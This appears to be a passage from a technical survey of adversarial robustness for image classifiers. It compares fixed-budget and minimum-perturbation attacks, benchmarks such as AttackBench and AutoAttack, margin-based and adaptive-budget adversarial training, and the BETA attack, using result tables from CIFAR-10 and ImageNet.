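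Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet networks, allowing each attack 1,000 queries per image. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN fooled ResNet18 on 65.8% of images, compared with 61.7% for PGD. FMN also had the higher success rate in four of the other five comparisons and tied with PGD in the fifth. These networks had no defence and the budgets were tiny, so the result may not hold for robust models.

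FMN and FAB have a clearer advantage when a researcher wants robust accuracy at several budgets, because one run covers them all. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five budgets, FAB with 100 restarts took about 12,100 seconds and PGD took 31,900 under ℓ2 or ℓ∞. PGD could save some time by skipping images it had already attacked successfully at a smaller budget.

### One solver for both problems

In 2023, Liang and colleagues removed one source of difference by using the same solver for both problems. They used PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. PyGRANSO doesn't need a projection, so it can handle distances that PGD and FAB can't, including ones based on another network's internal features.

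A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with its own limits, and this many constraints slow the solver down. Liang and colleagues' method, PWCF, combines the violations into a single number that is zero only when every value is valid. It stops when further progress looks unlikely and the constraints nearly hold, or when it reaches an iteration limit. In their tests, the default iteration limits for APGD and FAB in AutoAttack often stopped the search before it had found its best solution.

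PWCF mostly did about as well as the specialised attacks. On a CIFAR-10 model with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it left 81.02% robust accuracy and APGD left 81.06%, both with the logit-margin loss. With cross-entropy under ℓ∞, however, PWCF was much weaker, leaving 88.7% compared with 69.4% for APGD. On the minimum-perturbation problem, PWCF found perturbations with an average ℓ1 size of 12.0 on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.9 for FAB. The two were nearly equal under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. PWCF was about ten times slower than APGD but usually faster than FAB.

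Liang and colleagues also checked the two problems against each other. They first used PWCF to estimate each image's margin, then ran the fixed-budget attack with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times that margin. Perfect attacks would leave 100% robust accuracy at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger one. The measured accuracies were 98.3% and 13% under the ℓ1.5 norm, and 93.3% and 1% under the ℓ8 norm.

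At the smaller budget, the fixed-budget attack found some perturbations that the minimum-perturbation attack had missed. At the larger budget, the fixed-budget attack failed on some images even though a smaller successful perturbation was already known.

### Do the two problems produce different patterns?

Liang and colleagues measured how widely a perturbation spreads over an image by dividing its ℓ1 size by its ℓ2 size. This ratio is 1.4 for (0.3, −0.4) and 1 for (0.5, 0), the two-pixel perturbations from the first section. They applied the measure to 500 photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

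The norm had the most visible effect on the perturbations, which were most concentrated under ℓ1 and most spread out under ℓ∞ in both formulations. The perturbations also differed by solver, with PWCF's varying more than those of APGD or FAB.

The loss also made a difference, but not consistently. In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues report that, for one photograph of a fish, PWCF's pixel changes under ℓ2 clustered more closely around zero with the logit-margin loss than with cross-entropy. Under ℓ1, they clustered more closely with cross-entropy. These experiments therefore don't show that each problem has its own characteristic pattern.

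There is still reason to expect more varied perturbations from fixed-budget attacks. If the budget is larger than the margin and the loss only counts errors, every successful perturbation within the budget is equally good. On CIFAR-10, a common ℓ1 budget is 12, while the median perturbation that PWCF found had size 7.3, so the budget often exceeds the margin. A minimum-perturbation problem can also have several solutions, but they all have the same size.

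### AttackBench: many attacks with the same query limit

New attacks are usually published with experiments in which they beat older ones, but these experiments often differ in the models and amount of computation they use. AttackBench (Cinà et al., 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 queries per image. Each forward or backward pass through the model counted as one query, so 2,000 queries allow about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. Once an attack reached the limit, the software set its gradients to zero and kept the smallest successful perturbation the attack had found.

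Fixed-budget attacks had to split those queries among ten budgets, which left about 200 for each. The software doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success until it had an upper and a lower bound, then searched between them. Splitting the queries is a handicap if the attacker only cares about one budget, but the benchmark measures how small a perturbation each attack can find.

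To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot the robustness curve it produces and compare it with the curve from the best perturbation that any attack found for each image. The optimality score is:

(A × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

A is the model's ordinary accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Both areas stop at ε₀.

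Suppose the best perturbations for five images have sizes 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, as before. Then A is 0.8, ε₀ is 0.9 and the area is 0.38. If another attack finds perturbations of sizes 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, its area is 0.42 and its score is (0.72 − 0.42) / (0.72 − 0.38), or about 88%. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the benchmark found a smaller perturbation for any image, though one may still exist.

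The table shows the highest-scoring attack of each kind, with scores averaged over five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. PDPGD is a minimum-perturbation attack that adjusts its penalty weight as it runs. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

| Norm and dataset | Best minimum-perturbation attack | Best fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, CIFAR-10 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PGD-ℓ0, 66.7% |
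| ℓ0, ImageNet | σ-zero, 99.8% | PGD-ℓ0, 39.2% |
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% |
| ℓ1, ImageNet | PDPGD, 97.3% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | DDN, 98.6% | targeted APGD, 98.1% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | PDPGD, 90.8% | targeted APGD, 97.6% |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

Which kind of attack performs better depends on the norm. Minimum-perturbation attacks perform much better under ℓ0, fixed-budget attacks perform better under ℓ∞, and the results under ℓ1 and ℓ2 are close.

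Differences between implementations of the same attack were often much larger. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART's version used five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ2, two other versions of APGD, which used different default losses, scored 95.9% and 36.2%. Because implementations of the same attack can differ by about 60 points, a lead of two or three points for one kind of attack is weak evidence that its formulation is better.

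Nearly all of the best attacks of both kinds set the length of each step independently of the size of the gradient, and none of the top-ranked ones used a fixed step size.

### σ-zero and sparse changes

σ-zero's lead under ℓ0 is too large to dismiss in the same way. Like the 0-1 error, the number of changed pixels gives a gradient method no direction to follow. σ-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the count with a smooth approximation and resets very small changes to zero as it runs.

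However, FMN also looks for the smallest perturbation, and under ℓ0 it scored only 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% on ImageNet. σ-zero's success must therefore depend a lot on how it handles sparsity. VFGA, a faster attack for sparse changes, fooled the ImageNet models on only 63.6% of images, while σ-zero fooled them on every image.

### "Adversarial Frontiers": ensembles against AutoAttack

No single attack reached 100% in AttackBench, so combining attacks should give better estimates. AutoAttack already does this at a fixed budget. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a rescaled logit-margin loss, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients.

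In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a rival approach that combines minimum-perturbation attacks and produces the whole robustness curve. They used a pool of seven attacks, including FMN, DDN, PDPGD and σ-zero, with options to restart from random points or aim at particular wrong classes. A greedy algorithm divided the queries among the attacks. At each stage, it made the addition that raised the average optimality score most per extra query.

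They built the ensembles using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. The ensembles came in three sizes, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger one extended the previous one. Average scores on the new models were within 0.4 percentage points of those on the models used for construction, so the choice of attacks generalised well.

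The next table shows for how many of the 13 new models the ensembles were at least as effective as AutoAttack. The first two columns of results compare whole curves using the optimality score. The last two compare robust accuracy at the standard budget for each norm and dataset, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Standard budget, 12,000 queries | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
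|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles did best under ℓ2, where the smallest one was enough. Under ℓ∞, they did well on whole curves, but AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues point out that testing at that budget favours AutoAttack, because they chose their attacks to do well across the whole curve.

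The whole-curve test may favour the ensembles. AutoAttack doesn't return a smallest perturbation, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve lies below the line between two budgets, the line overestimates robust accuracy and makes AutoAttack look weaker. The differences under ℓ∞ are small enough for this to matter, since most of the scores were above 99%.

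The attacks also used different amounts of computation. The number of queries AutoAttack needs at a standard perturbation budget depends on the model, and under ℓ1 it ranged from 219 to 3,682 on the new models. The ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 models with 12,000 queries, but on only two with 4,000. However, the ensemble's queries give the whole curve, while AutoAttack's give only one point on it.

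A more fundamental problem is that both sides of the comparison combine elements of the two formulations. AutoAttack includes FAB, a minimum-perturbation attack, and the ensembles rely heavily on a version of APGD that Scionis and colleagues adapted to search for the smallest perturbation. This version keeps most of APGD's update rule but, like FMN, shrinks the budget after a success and expands it after a failure. It received 9,000 of the 12,000 queries under ℓ1 and 7,500 under ℓ∞. Comparing it with ordinary APGD, using the same loss and number of queries, would come closer to isolating the effect of the formulation.

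The ensembles also include no gradient-free attack like Square Attack, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles can't reliably evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients.

### When robustness curves cross

When two robustness curves cross, the ranking at one budget reverses at another, as in this example with invented numbers.

| Perturbation budget | Robust accuracy of model A | Robust accuracy of model B |
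|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 58% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | 5% | 30% |

A benchmark with a budget of 0.5 would rank A first. But many of A's images have margins only slightly above 0.5, so its accuracy drops sharply just above that budget, and at 0.75 B is 15 points more accurate.

Scionis and colleagues found that which of two CIFAR-10 models was more robust to ℓ2 attacks depended on the budget. At the standard budget of 0.5, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model was more robust.

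When they varied the ℓ∞ budget for ten ImageNet defences, all ten moved by at least two places in AutoAttack's ranking. However, they observed just one pair under ℓ∞ that changed order only at budgets above the standard one. The ranking at the standard budget may therefore be a better guide to larger ℓ∞ perturbations than the overall movement suggests.

To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues imagine an ideal defence whose margin on each image is the largest found among all the models. A defence's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal one. The two CIFAR-10 models score almost the same, 59.5% for the first and 60.4% for the second. Like the average margin, the score rises with robustness at budgets that no likely attacker would use.

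It doesn't remove the need to choose a norm either. The best CIFAR-10 defence under ℓ∞ scored 87.7%, but under ℓ1 it scored only 25.5% and came fourteenth out of 20.

Whole curves can also save computation when a new defence is clearly weak. Extra queries can only find smaller perturbations, so they can lower a model's estimated curve but never raise it. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the researcher can reject the new defence without running the other 8,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues give an example under ℓ∞ in which the new defence's curve is lower at every budget.

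## Experiments that train models for distance or for a fixed budget

Adversarial training runs an attack at every step, so the trainer also has to choose between the two attack problems. The standard method uses a fixed budget, while one alternative trains on the smallest successful perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the alternative first looked slightly better than the standard method, but it did worse in later tests with stronger attacks.

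### How Max-Margin Adversarial training works

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proposed Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, which tries to increase the margin of each training image up to a cap. If the model classifies an image correctly, the penalty is the cap minus the margin, or zero once the margin passes the cap. With a cap of 32/255, the penalty is 22/255 for a margin of 10/255 and zero for a margin of 40/255. If the model misclassifies the image, there is no margin to increase, so the penalty is the ordinary classification loss.

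In practice, the trainer repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images and separate the ones the model gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, run PGD with a budget equal to the margin found for that image in the previous epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data).
3. Search along the line from the original image through PGD's result for the point where the prediction changes. If PGD succeeded, search inwards, and if it failed, search outwards.
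4. Keep the perturbed image only if the perturbation is smaller than the cap.
5. Hold the perturbations fixed and update θ once to lower the cross-entropy on the wrong images, the correct originals and the perturbed images. The correct originals have a weight of 1/3 and the perturbed images 2/3.

Training includes the original images because training only on perturbed images made the loss nearly flat around each image, so PGD had little gradient to follow in step 2.

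The search uses a smoothed logit-margin loss that accounts for every wrong class, not just the highest-scoring one. The point where this loss is zero is never farther from the image than the real boundary, so increasing the distance to that point raises a lower bound on the margin. Every model gives the right class a probability of exactly one half there, so progress appears as longer perturbations, not as a lower loss on freshly attacked images.

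### Why lowering the loss at the boundary increases the margin

In this game the model's parameters determine which perturbations succeed, so it isn't obvious how to differentiate the margin. Write L(δ, θ) for the loss, δ\* for the smallest successful perturbation and d for its ℓ2 size. If θ changes slightly, by dθ, then δ\* changes by some dδ\*. The new δ\* must still lie on the boundary, where the loss is 0, so the two effects on the loss cancel:

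∇θL · dθ + ∇δL · dδ\* = 0

At the nearest boundary point, δ\* has the same direction as ∇δL. Otherwise, the attacker could slide along the boundary and get closer to the original image. The change in the perturbation's length is therefore:

dd = (∇δL · dδ\*) / ‖∇δL‖₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the gradient of the margin:

∇θd = −∇θL / ‖∇δL‖₂

The margin grows when the loss at δ\* falls. Ding and colleagues omit the minus sign for this inverse relationship in their formula, but their algorithm lowers the loss, so the omission doesn't affect the training.

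We can check the sign with the earlier linear model, which had the score 3a + 4b − 5. At the input (2, 1), the margin was 1 and the nearest boundary point was (1.4, 0.2). Raising the first weight by 0.1 lowers the loss at that boundary point by 0.14. The gradient of the loss has length 5, so the formula predicts that the margin will grow by 0.14/5 = 0.028. Recomputing the margin gives about 1.028, whereas the formula without the minus sign would predict a smaller margin.

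The derivation assumes a smooth loss, a smooth norm and a single nearest boundary point. If two boundary points are equally close, pushing one away leaves the margin unchanged. Ding and colleagues also prove a weaker result for networks and norms that aren't smooth. If the nearest point is unique, a suitable update still increases the margin. But too large a step can create a new error closer to the image.

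Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, extended the gradient formula to ℓ∞ and pointed out that MMA ignores the formula's denominator, the length of the loss gradient at the boundary point. If that length is 5 for one image and 50 for another, lowering the loss by 0.1 adds about 0.02 to the first margin and 0.002 to the second. MMA weights both reductions equally, so it doesn't exactly follow the gradient of the average margin.

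### What fixed-budget training does to the margin

Ding and colleagues also worked out how standard adversarial training affects the margin of a single image. Suppose an update lowers the largest loss within the budget from its old value, ρ. No perturbation within the budget reaches ρ any more, so the smallest perturbation that does reach it can't have become smaller.

The update's effect on the margin depends on the budget ε. If ε equals the margin, ρ is 0 and the update increases the margin. If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative and the update increases only a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, ρ is positive and the update increases only an upper bound.

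Either bound can increase while the margin shrinks. In a one-dimensional example of this, the loss before the update is δ − 1 after a perturbation of size δ, so the margin is 1.

| Budget | Loss after the update | Largest loss within the budget | Smallest perturbation that reaches ρ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2δ − 1.6 | −0.5 → −0.6 | 0.5 → 0.55 | 1 → 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5δ − 0.6 | 0 → −0.1 | 1 → 1.2 | 1 → 1.2 |
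| 2 | 0.5δ − 0.25 | 1 → 0.75 | 2 → 2.5 | 1 → 0.5 |

With a budget of 0.5, the margin falls but can't drop below 0.5, so the image stays safe from an attacker with that budget. With a budget of 2, the attacker could already fool the model on this image and still can after the update. The update lowers the loss, but it makes the image vulnerable to perturbations of size between 0.5 and 1 that used to fail.

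Xu and colleagues looked for such changes in real networks by applying one step of standard adversarial training, with a budget of 8/255, to two partly trained CIFAR-10 models. In each model, about 29% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 ended up closer to the decision boundary. The theorem allows this, but the effect it describes may not be the main cause, because each update is computed from a whole batch and an improvement for one image can hurt another.

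### The first results on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 training images. After fixed-budget training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. They concluded that fixed-budget training fails to increase the margins of hard images while it keeps increasing those of easy ones. However, the fixed budget in this comparison was 2.5, five times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, and a budget that large makes this failure especially likely.

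The ℓ∞ evaluation used 320 runs of PGD per image; 10 targeted the model directly and 310 came from attacks on other models. In the table, the number after each method is its cap or training budget in units of 1/255. TRADES is a fixed-budget method that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when a perturbation within the budget changes the model's output. The last column averages robust accuracy over eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.

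| Model | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 19.15% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 22.51% |
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 20.03% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 23.21% |
| PGD-24 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.83% |
| PGD-24, budget raised gradually | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 22.55% |
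| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 23.65% |

MMA-32 was only 0.71 points better than PGD-8 at 8/255 but much better at 16/255, and the two models had similar accuracy on unaltered images. PGD-16 matched MMA-32's average only by losing more than 15 points of accuracy on unaltered images. MMA was also less sensitive to its setting, and it learned a usable classifier even with a cap of 32/255, far beyond what any of these models could withstand.

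TRADES beat MMA-32 at 8/255 and on average, although MMA-32 was slightly better at 16/255 and above. The comparison isn't controlled, because Ding and colleagues downloaded a TRADES network that was deeper than theirs and two and a half times as wide.

PGD-24 reached an accuracy of about 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. Training with the same final budget worked when Ding and colleagues raised the budget steadily from 0 over the first 50 epochs. This fits their theorem, since a small early budget is less likely to exceed the margins. Starting with weak attacks may also make training easier. On MNIST under ℓ∞, gradually raising one budget for all images did as well as MMA, so that task didn't seem to need a separate distance for each image.

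### What stronger attacks found

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack and tested the released MMA-32 network with it. At 8/255, they measured 41.44% robust accuracy instead of 47.18%. RobustBench lists the same figure, which puts MMA 84th among 98 CIFAR-10 defences.

The 5.74-point correction is about eight times MMA's original lead over PGD-8. PGD-8 might also have done worse under AutoAttack, so the correction doesn't show which of the two was better. But the original attacks seem to have overestimated MMA's robustness in particular. On a network released by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 44.70% under Ding and colleagues' direct attacks and 44.04% under AutoAttack, a difference of 0.66 points.

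Most of the missed errors were found by targeting particular wrong classes. The MMA network's accuracy was 50.26% under an attack that accepted any wrong class, but 41.74% under a version that targeted nine wrong classes in turn. The same change in attack altered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by less than two percentage points.

Ding and colleagues had seen a related warning sign in an early version of their model, trained without the original images in the loss. Its accuracy was 53.70% under direct attacks, but fell to 46.31% when they added attacks built on other models. The gap was about three points for the final version. They doubted that misleading gradients caused the gap, because an attack that doesn't use gradients found no additional errors on the 100 images they tried.

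The same weakness may have affected training. MMA's training search started from a 10-step PGD attack that accepted any wrong class. If the search missed a nearer error in another direction, training lowered the loss at the wrong boundary point, and the gradient result no longer guarantees that doing so increases the margin. But under ℓ2, AutoAttack lowered MMA's robust accuracy only from 66.18% to 66.09%, so not all versions of the method have this problem.

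Xu and colleagues made a better controlled comparison in 2023. They trained the same type of network with each method and tested it with AutoAttack under ℓ∞:

| Training method | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
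| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

MMA was worse than standard training at every budget, including the larger ones where it had originally looked strongest. Xu and colleagues chose each method's settings to do well at 8/255, which may have put MMA at some disadvantage at other budgets, but it was also nine points worse at 8/255.

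DyART, the paper's own method, also trains for distance. It uses the gradient formula with its denominator and penalises small margins much more heavily than large ones, ignoring any above 16/255. In one test on a partly trained model, the boundary moved towards 29.2% of the most vulnerable images, and DyART reduced that share to 15.3%. DyART beat standard training at all five budgets, so MMA's poor results don't show that training for distance generally works badly. It also beat TRADES at budgets up to 8/255 but did worse at larger ones.

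### A different budget for each image

Adversarial training can also keep the fixed-budget attack but use a separate ε for each image. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue that a uniform budget requires robustness that is impossible to achieve on some images. Their example is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird that a perturbation of 8/255 can turn into what looks like a deer. A model that classifies every image within that budget of the photograph as a bird has to misclassify similar pictures of real deer.

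The method stores a budget for every training image. At each epoch it tries a slightly larger budget, and chooses it if PGD fails to fool the model. If PGD succeeds, the method tests the old budget, keeping it if PGD fails there and choosing a smaller one otherwise. It then moves the stored budget part of the way towards the chosen value. The budgets thus follow the margins without a search for an exact boundary point.

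On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, this raised ordinary accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26% but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 42.36% to 41.16%. With a larger network, ordinary accuracy rose from 86.85% to 91.34% and robust accuracy from 44.84% to 46.54%, but accuracy on attacks transferred from another model fell from 62.77% to 58.20%.

The cost was clearer on ImageNet, where the fixed-budget model had trained at 16/255:

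| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Adaptive budgets | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

Adaptive budgets did better against perturbations up to 8/255 and much worse at 16/255, so the better choice depends on how strong an attack the defender expects. The ImageNet attacks each targeted one randomly chosen wrong class, and such attacks are easier to resist than those that may cause any error. Balaji and colleagues tested with PGD and transferred attacks, not AutoAttack, and the MMA results show that the choice of attack can make a large difference.

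The method also needs one or two attack runs per image to choose the budget, in addition to the one that produces the training example. Early in training, when predictions are nearly random, the budgets would shrink rapidly, so Balaji and colleagues first trained with a uniform budget, usually for 10 epochs. Without this warm-up, ResNet-18's robust accuracy was about three points lower.

Later methods estimated each image's vulnerability in other ways. In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) used DeepFool to sort correctly classified images into three groups by margin and gave each group its own budget. They did not perturb misclassified images.

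*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) describes several related methods, including GAIRAT, which weights each image based on how many attack steps it takes to make the model misclassify it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was only 38.16%, 15 points less than standard training. The number of steps is an unreliable estimate of distance, and adapting to a poor estimate of the margin can evidently do worse than not adapting.

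Large margins can also harm people who have a legitimate reason to change a model's decision. When a model rejects a loan application, the distance to the boundary reflects how much the applicant would have to change to get approval. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, note that training with larger uniform budgets increases the required change. They found that adaptive budgets improved robustness with little effect on the size of that change.

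### Fixed budgets in current practice

Leading methods still train with a fixed budget. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), reaches 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Its training uses 10-step PGD at the same budget, the TRADES loss and 300 million synthetic images. The next four entries either train in much the same way or modify a network trained that way.

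Researchers still rely on the ranking, although the newest of its 98 defences are from 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models from RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses several of RobustBench's leading entries as baselines. On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies four main robust models, all trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. One of them, ConvNeXt-L, has 78.8% accuracy on unperturbed images and 60.1% under AutoAttack.

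New training methods usually start from the same setting. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), for example, trains with 10-step PGD at 8/255 and describes its settings as common. Large fixed budgets remain difficult for fast adversarial training, which saves time by using attacks that need less computation. In *SORA*'s (2026) tests, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced one method's robust accuracy from 43% to zero. The accuracy of SORA, which adapts the attack's step size but keeps the budget fixed, fell from 49% to 27%.

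*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the uniform budget of 8/255 with an adaptive one, based on how confident the model is about each image compared with the others.

Fixed-budget models dominate RobustBench, but this is weak evidence that a fixed budget is the better training objective. The benchmark tests only at 8/255, which favours models trained at that budget. The leading entries also use far more data and computation than the early distance-based methods did. The distance-based DyART ranks 18th, with 63.89% robust accuracy, using 10 million synthetic images. A fixed-budget entry with the same architecture reaches 67.31%, but it uses 20 million, so this closer comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formulation either.

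More computation may not make models trained for a fixed budget much more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that using 10-step attacks makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, based on the trend across models and datasets of different sizes. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best model. In roughly a tenth of these images, the original label no longer matched what people saw.

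Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should have to produce images that still match their labels. Their result supports Balaji and colleagues' claim that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some images. With adaptive budgets, models could be trained without having to keep the original answer on those images, but a benchmark that tests every image at 8/255 would still count a changed answer as an error.

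## Experiments that give attacker and defender different objectives

A game with a fixed perturbation budget can still be non-zero-sum if the players optimise different losses. Researchers have given attacker and defender different objectives in image classification, spam filtering and the safety training of language models, though they usually changed other things at the same time.

### Why cross-entropy misleads an attacker

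Robey and colleagues begin their argument with how differently the attacker and defender use a surrogate loss. When a model misclassifies an input, it gives the right class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2 (about 0.69). Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is therefore at least 1 on every error and never negative, so its average is an upper bound on the error rate. A defender who reduces this average to 0.2 knows that the model misclassifies at most 20% of the inputs.

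An attacker gets no such assurance from raising an upper bound, because the bound can rise while the model's answer stays correct. The earlier example used 1,000 classes, but this can happen with only ten. An answer that gives the right class a probability of 0.11 can be correct and have a cross-entropy of 2.21, while a wrong answer that gives the right class a probability of 0.49 has a cross-entropy of 0.71.

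This can happen even with a linear classifier. Robey and colleagues construct one with two features, a and b, and three classes, whose scores are −b, −a and a. At the input (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so the classifier correctly predicts the first class. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

| The attacker maximises | Best perturbation | New scores | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
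| cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | right |
| logit-margin loss | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

Both attackers solve their problems exactly. The cross-entropy attacker uses the whole budget to lower the right class's score, which brings both wrong classes closer but leaves them just short. It fails even though the budget exceeds the input's margin of about 0.71. The second attacker succeeds by letting one wrong class fall behind so that the other can overtake the right class.

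In Robey and colleagues' formulation, the attacker maximises the logit-margin loss, and the defender minimises cross-entropy on the resulting perturbed inputs. These losses don't add up to a constant, so the game is non-zero-sum. The players' underlying goals are still zero-sum, because the attacker wants more errors and the defender wants fewer. The proposal changes only how the players optimise for those goals.

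Robey and colleagues also claim to prove that the attacker and defender must optimise different objectives to keep their guarantees. This claim is too strong. With two classes, the same perturbation maximises both cross-entropy and the logit-margin loss. With more classes, both players could use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 + logit-margin loss). It is at least 1 on every error, so it upper-bounds the error rate, and any perturbation that maximises the logit-margin loss also maximises the hinge loss. This game is zero-sum and avoids the problem in the example. The argument therefore counts against cross-entropy as the attacker's objective, not against zero-sum training in general.

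Lowering an upper bound on the error may also fail to produce the model with the fewest errors. Robey and colleagues cite two papers claiming that no convex loss guarantees the fewest errors for linear models under attack, and a third that disputes the claim.

### The BETA attack

Robey and colleagues turn the attacker's side of their game into an algorithm called BETA (Best Targeted Attack):

1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
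2. Take a gradient step that raises that class's score relative to the right class's score.
3. Move the perturbation back inside the budget and clip the pixels to valid values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Return the perturbation that gives its wrong class the largest lead, or the smallest deficit if none succeeded.

On CIFAR-10 this means nine searches per image, so an attack with 30 steps per search takes 270 gradient steps. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the attack would take 999 searches per image.

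Robey and colleagues ran the 30-step version of BETA on nine leading CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255. Its estimates of robust accuracy were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, and it was about five times faster on average. On the strongest model, robust accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack.

However, targeted APGD, one of AutoAttack's four components, did slightly better than BETA on eight of the models and tied on the ninth, also with 30 steps. Like BETA, it compares logits and aims at particular wrong classes. The results support this kind of attack but show no advantage for BETA over an earlier method. Carlini and Wagner used differences between logits in 2016, and Robey and colleagues credit Gowal and others with showing in 2019 that attacks on several target classes measure robustness more accurately.

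### Training against BETA

Robey and colleagues' more distinctive claim is that the attacker's use of cross-entropy causes robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks partway through training and then falls. The fall typically begins soon after the trainer first lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates to θ.

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and compared the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, with the last one. MART is another fixed-budget training method. PGD, TRADES and MART used ten steps, and the number after BETA is the number of steps per wrong class.

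| Training method | No attack, best checkpoint | 40-step PGD, best → last | APGD, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71% | 45.91% → 39.45% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 47.76% → 42.92% | 43.34% → 41.33% |
| MART | 78.80% | 48.41% → 41.55% | 45.00% → 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% → 45.00% | 44.32% → 44.12% |
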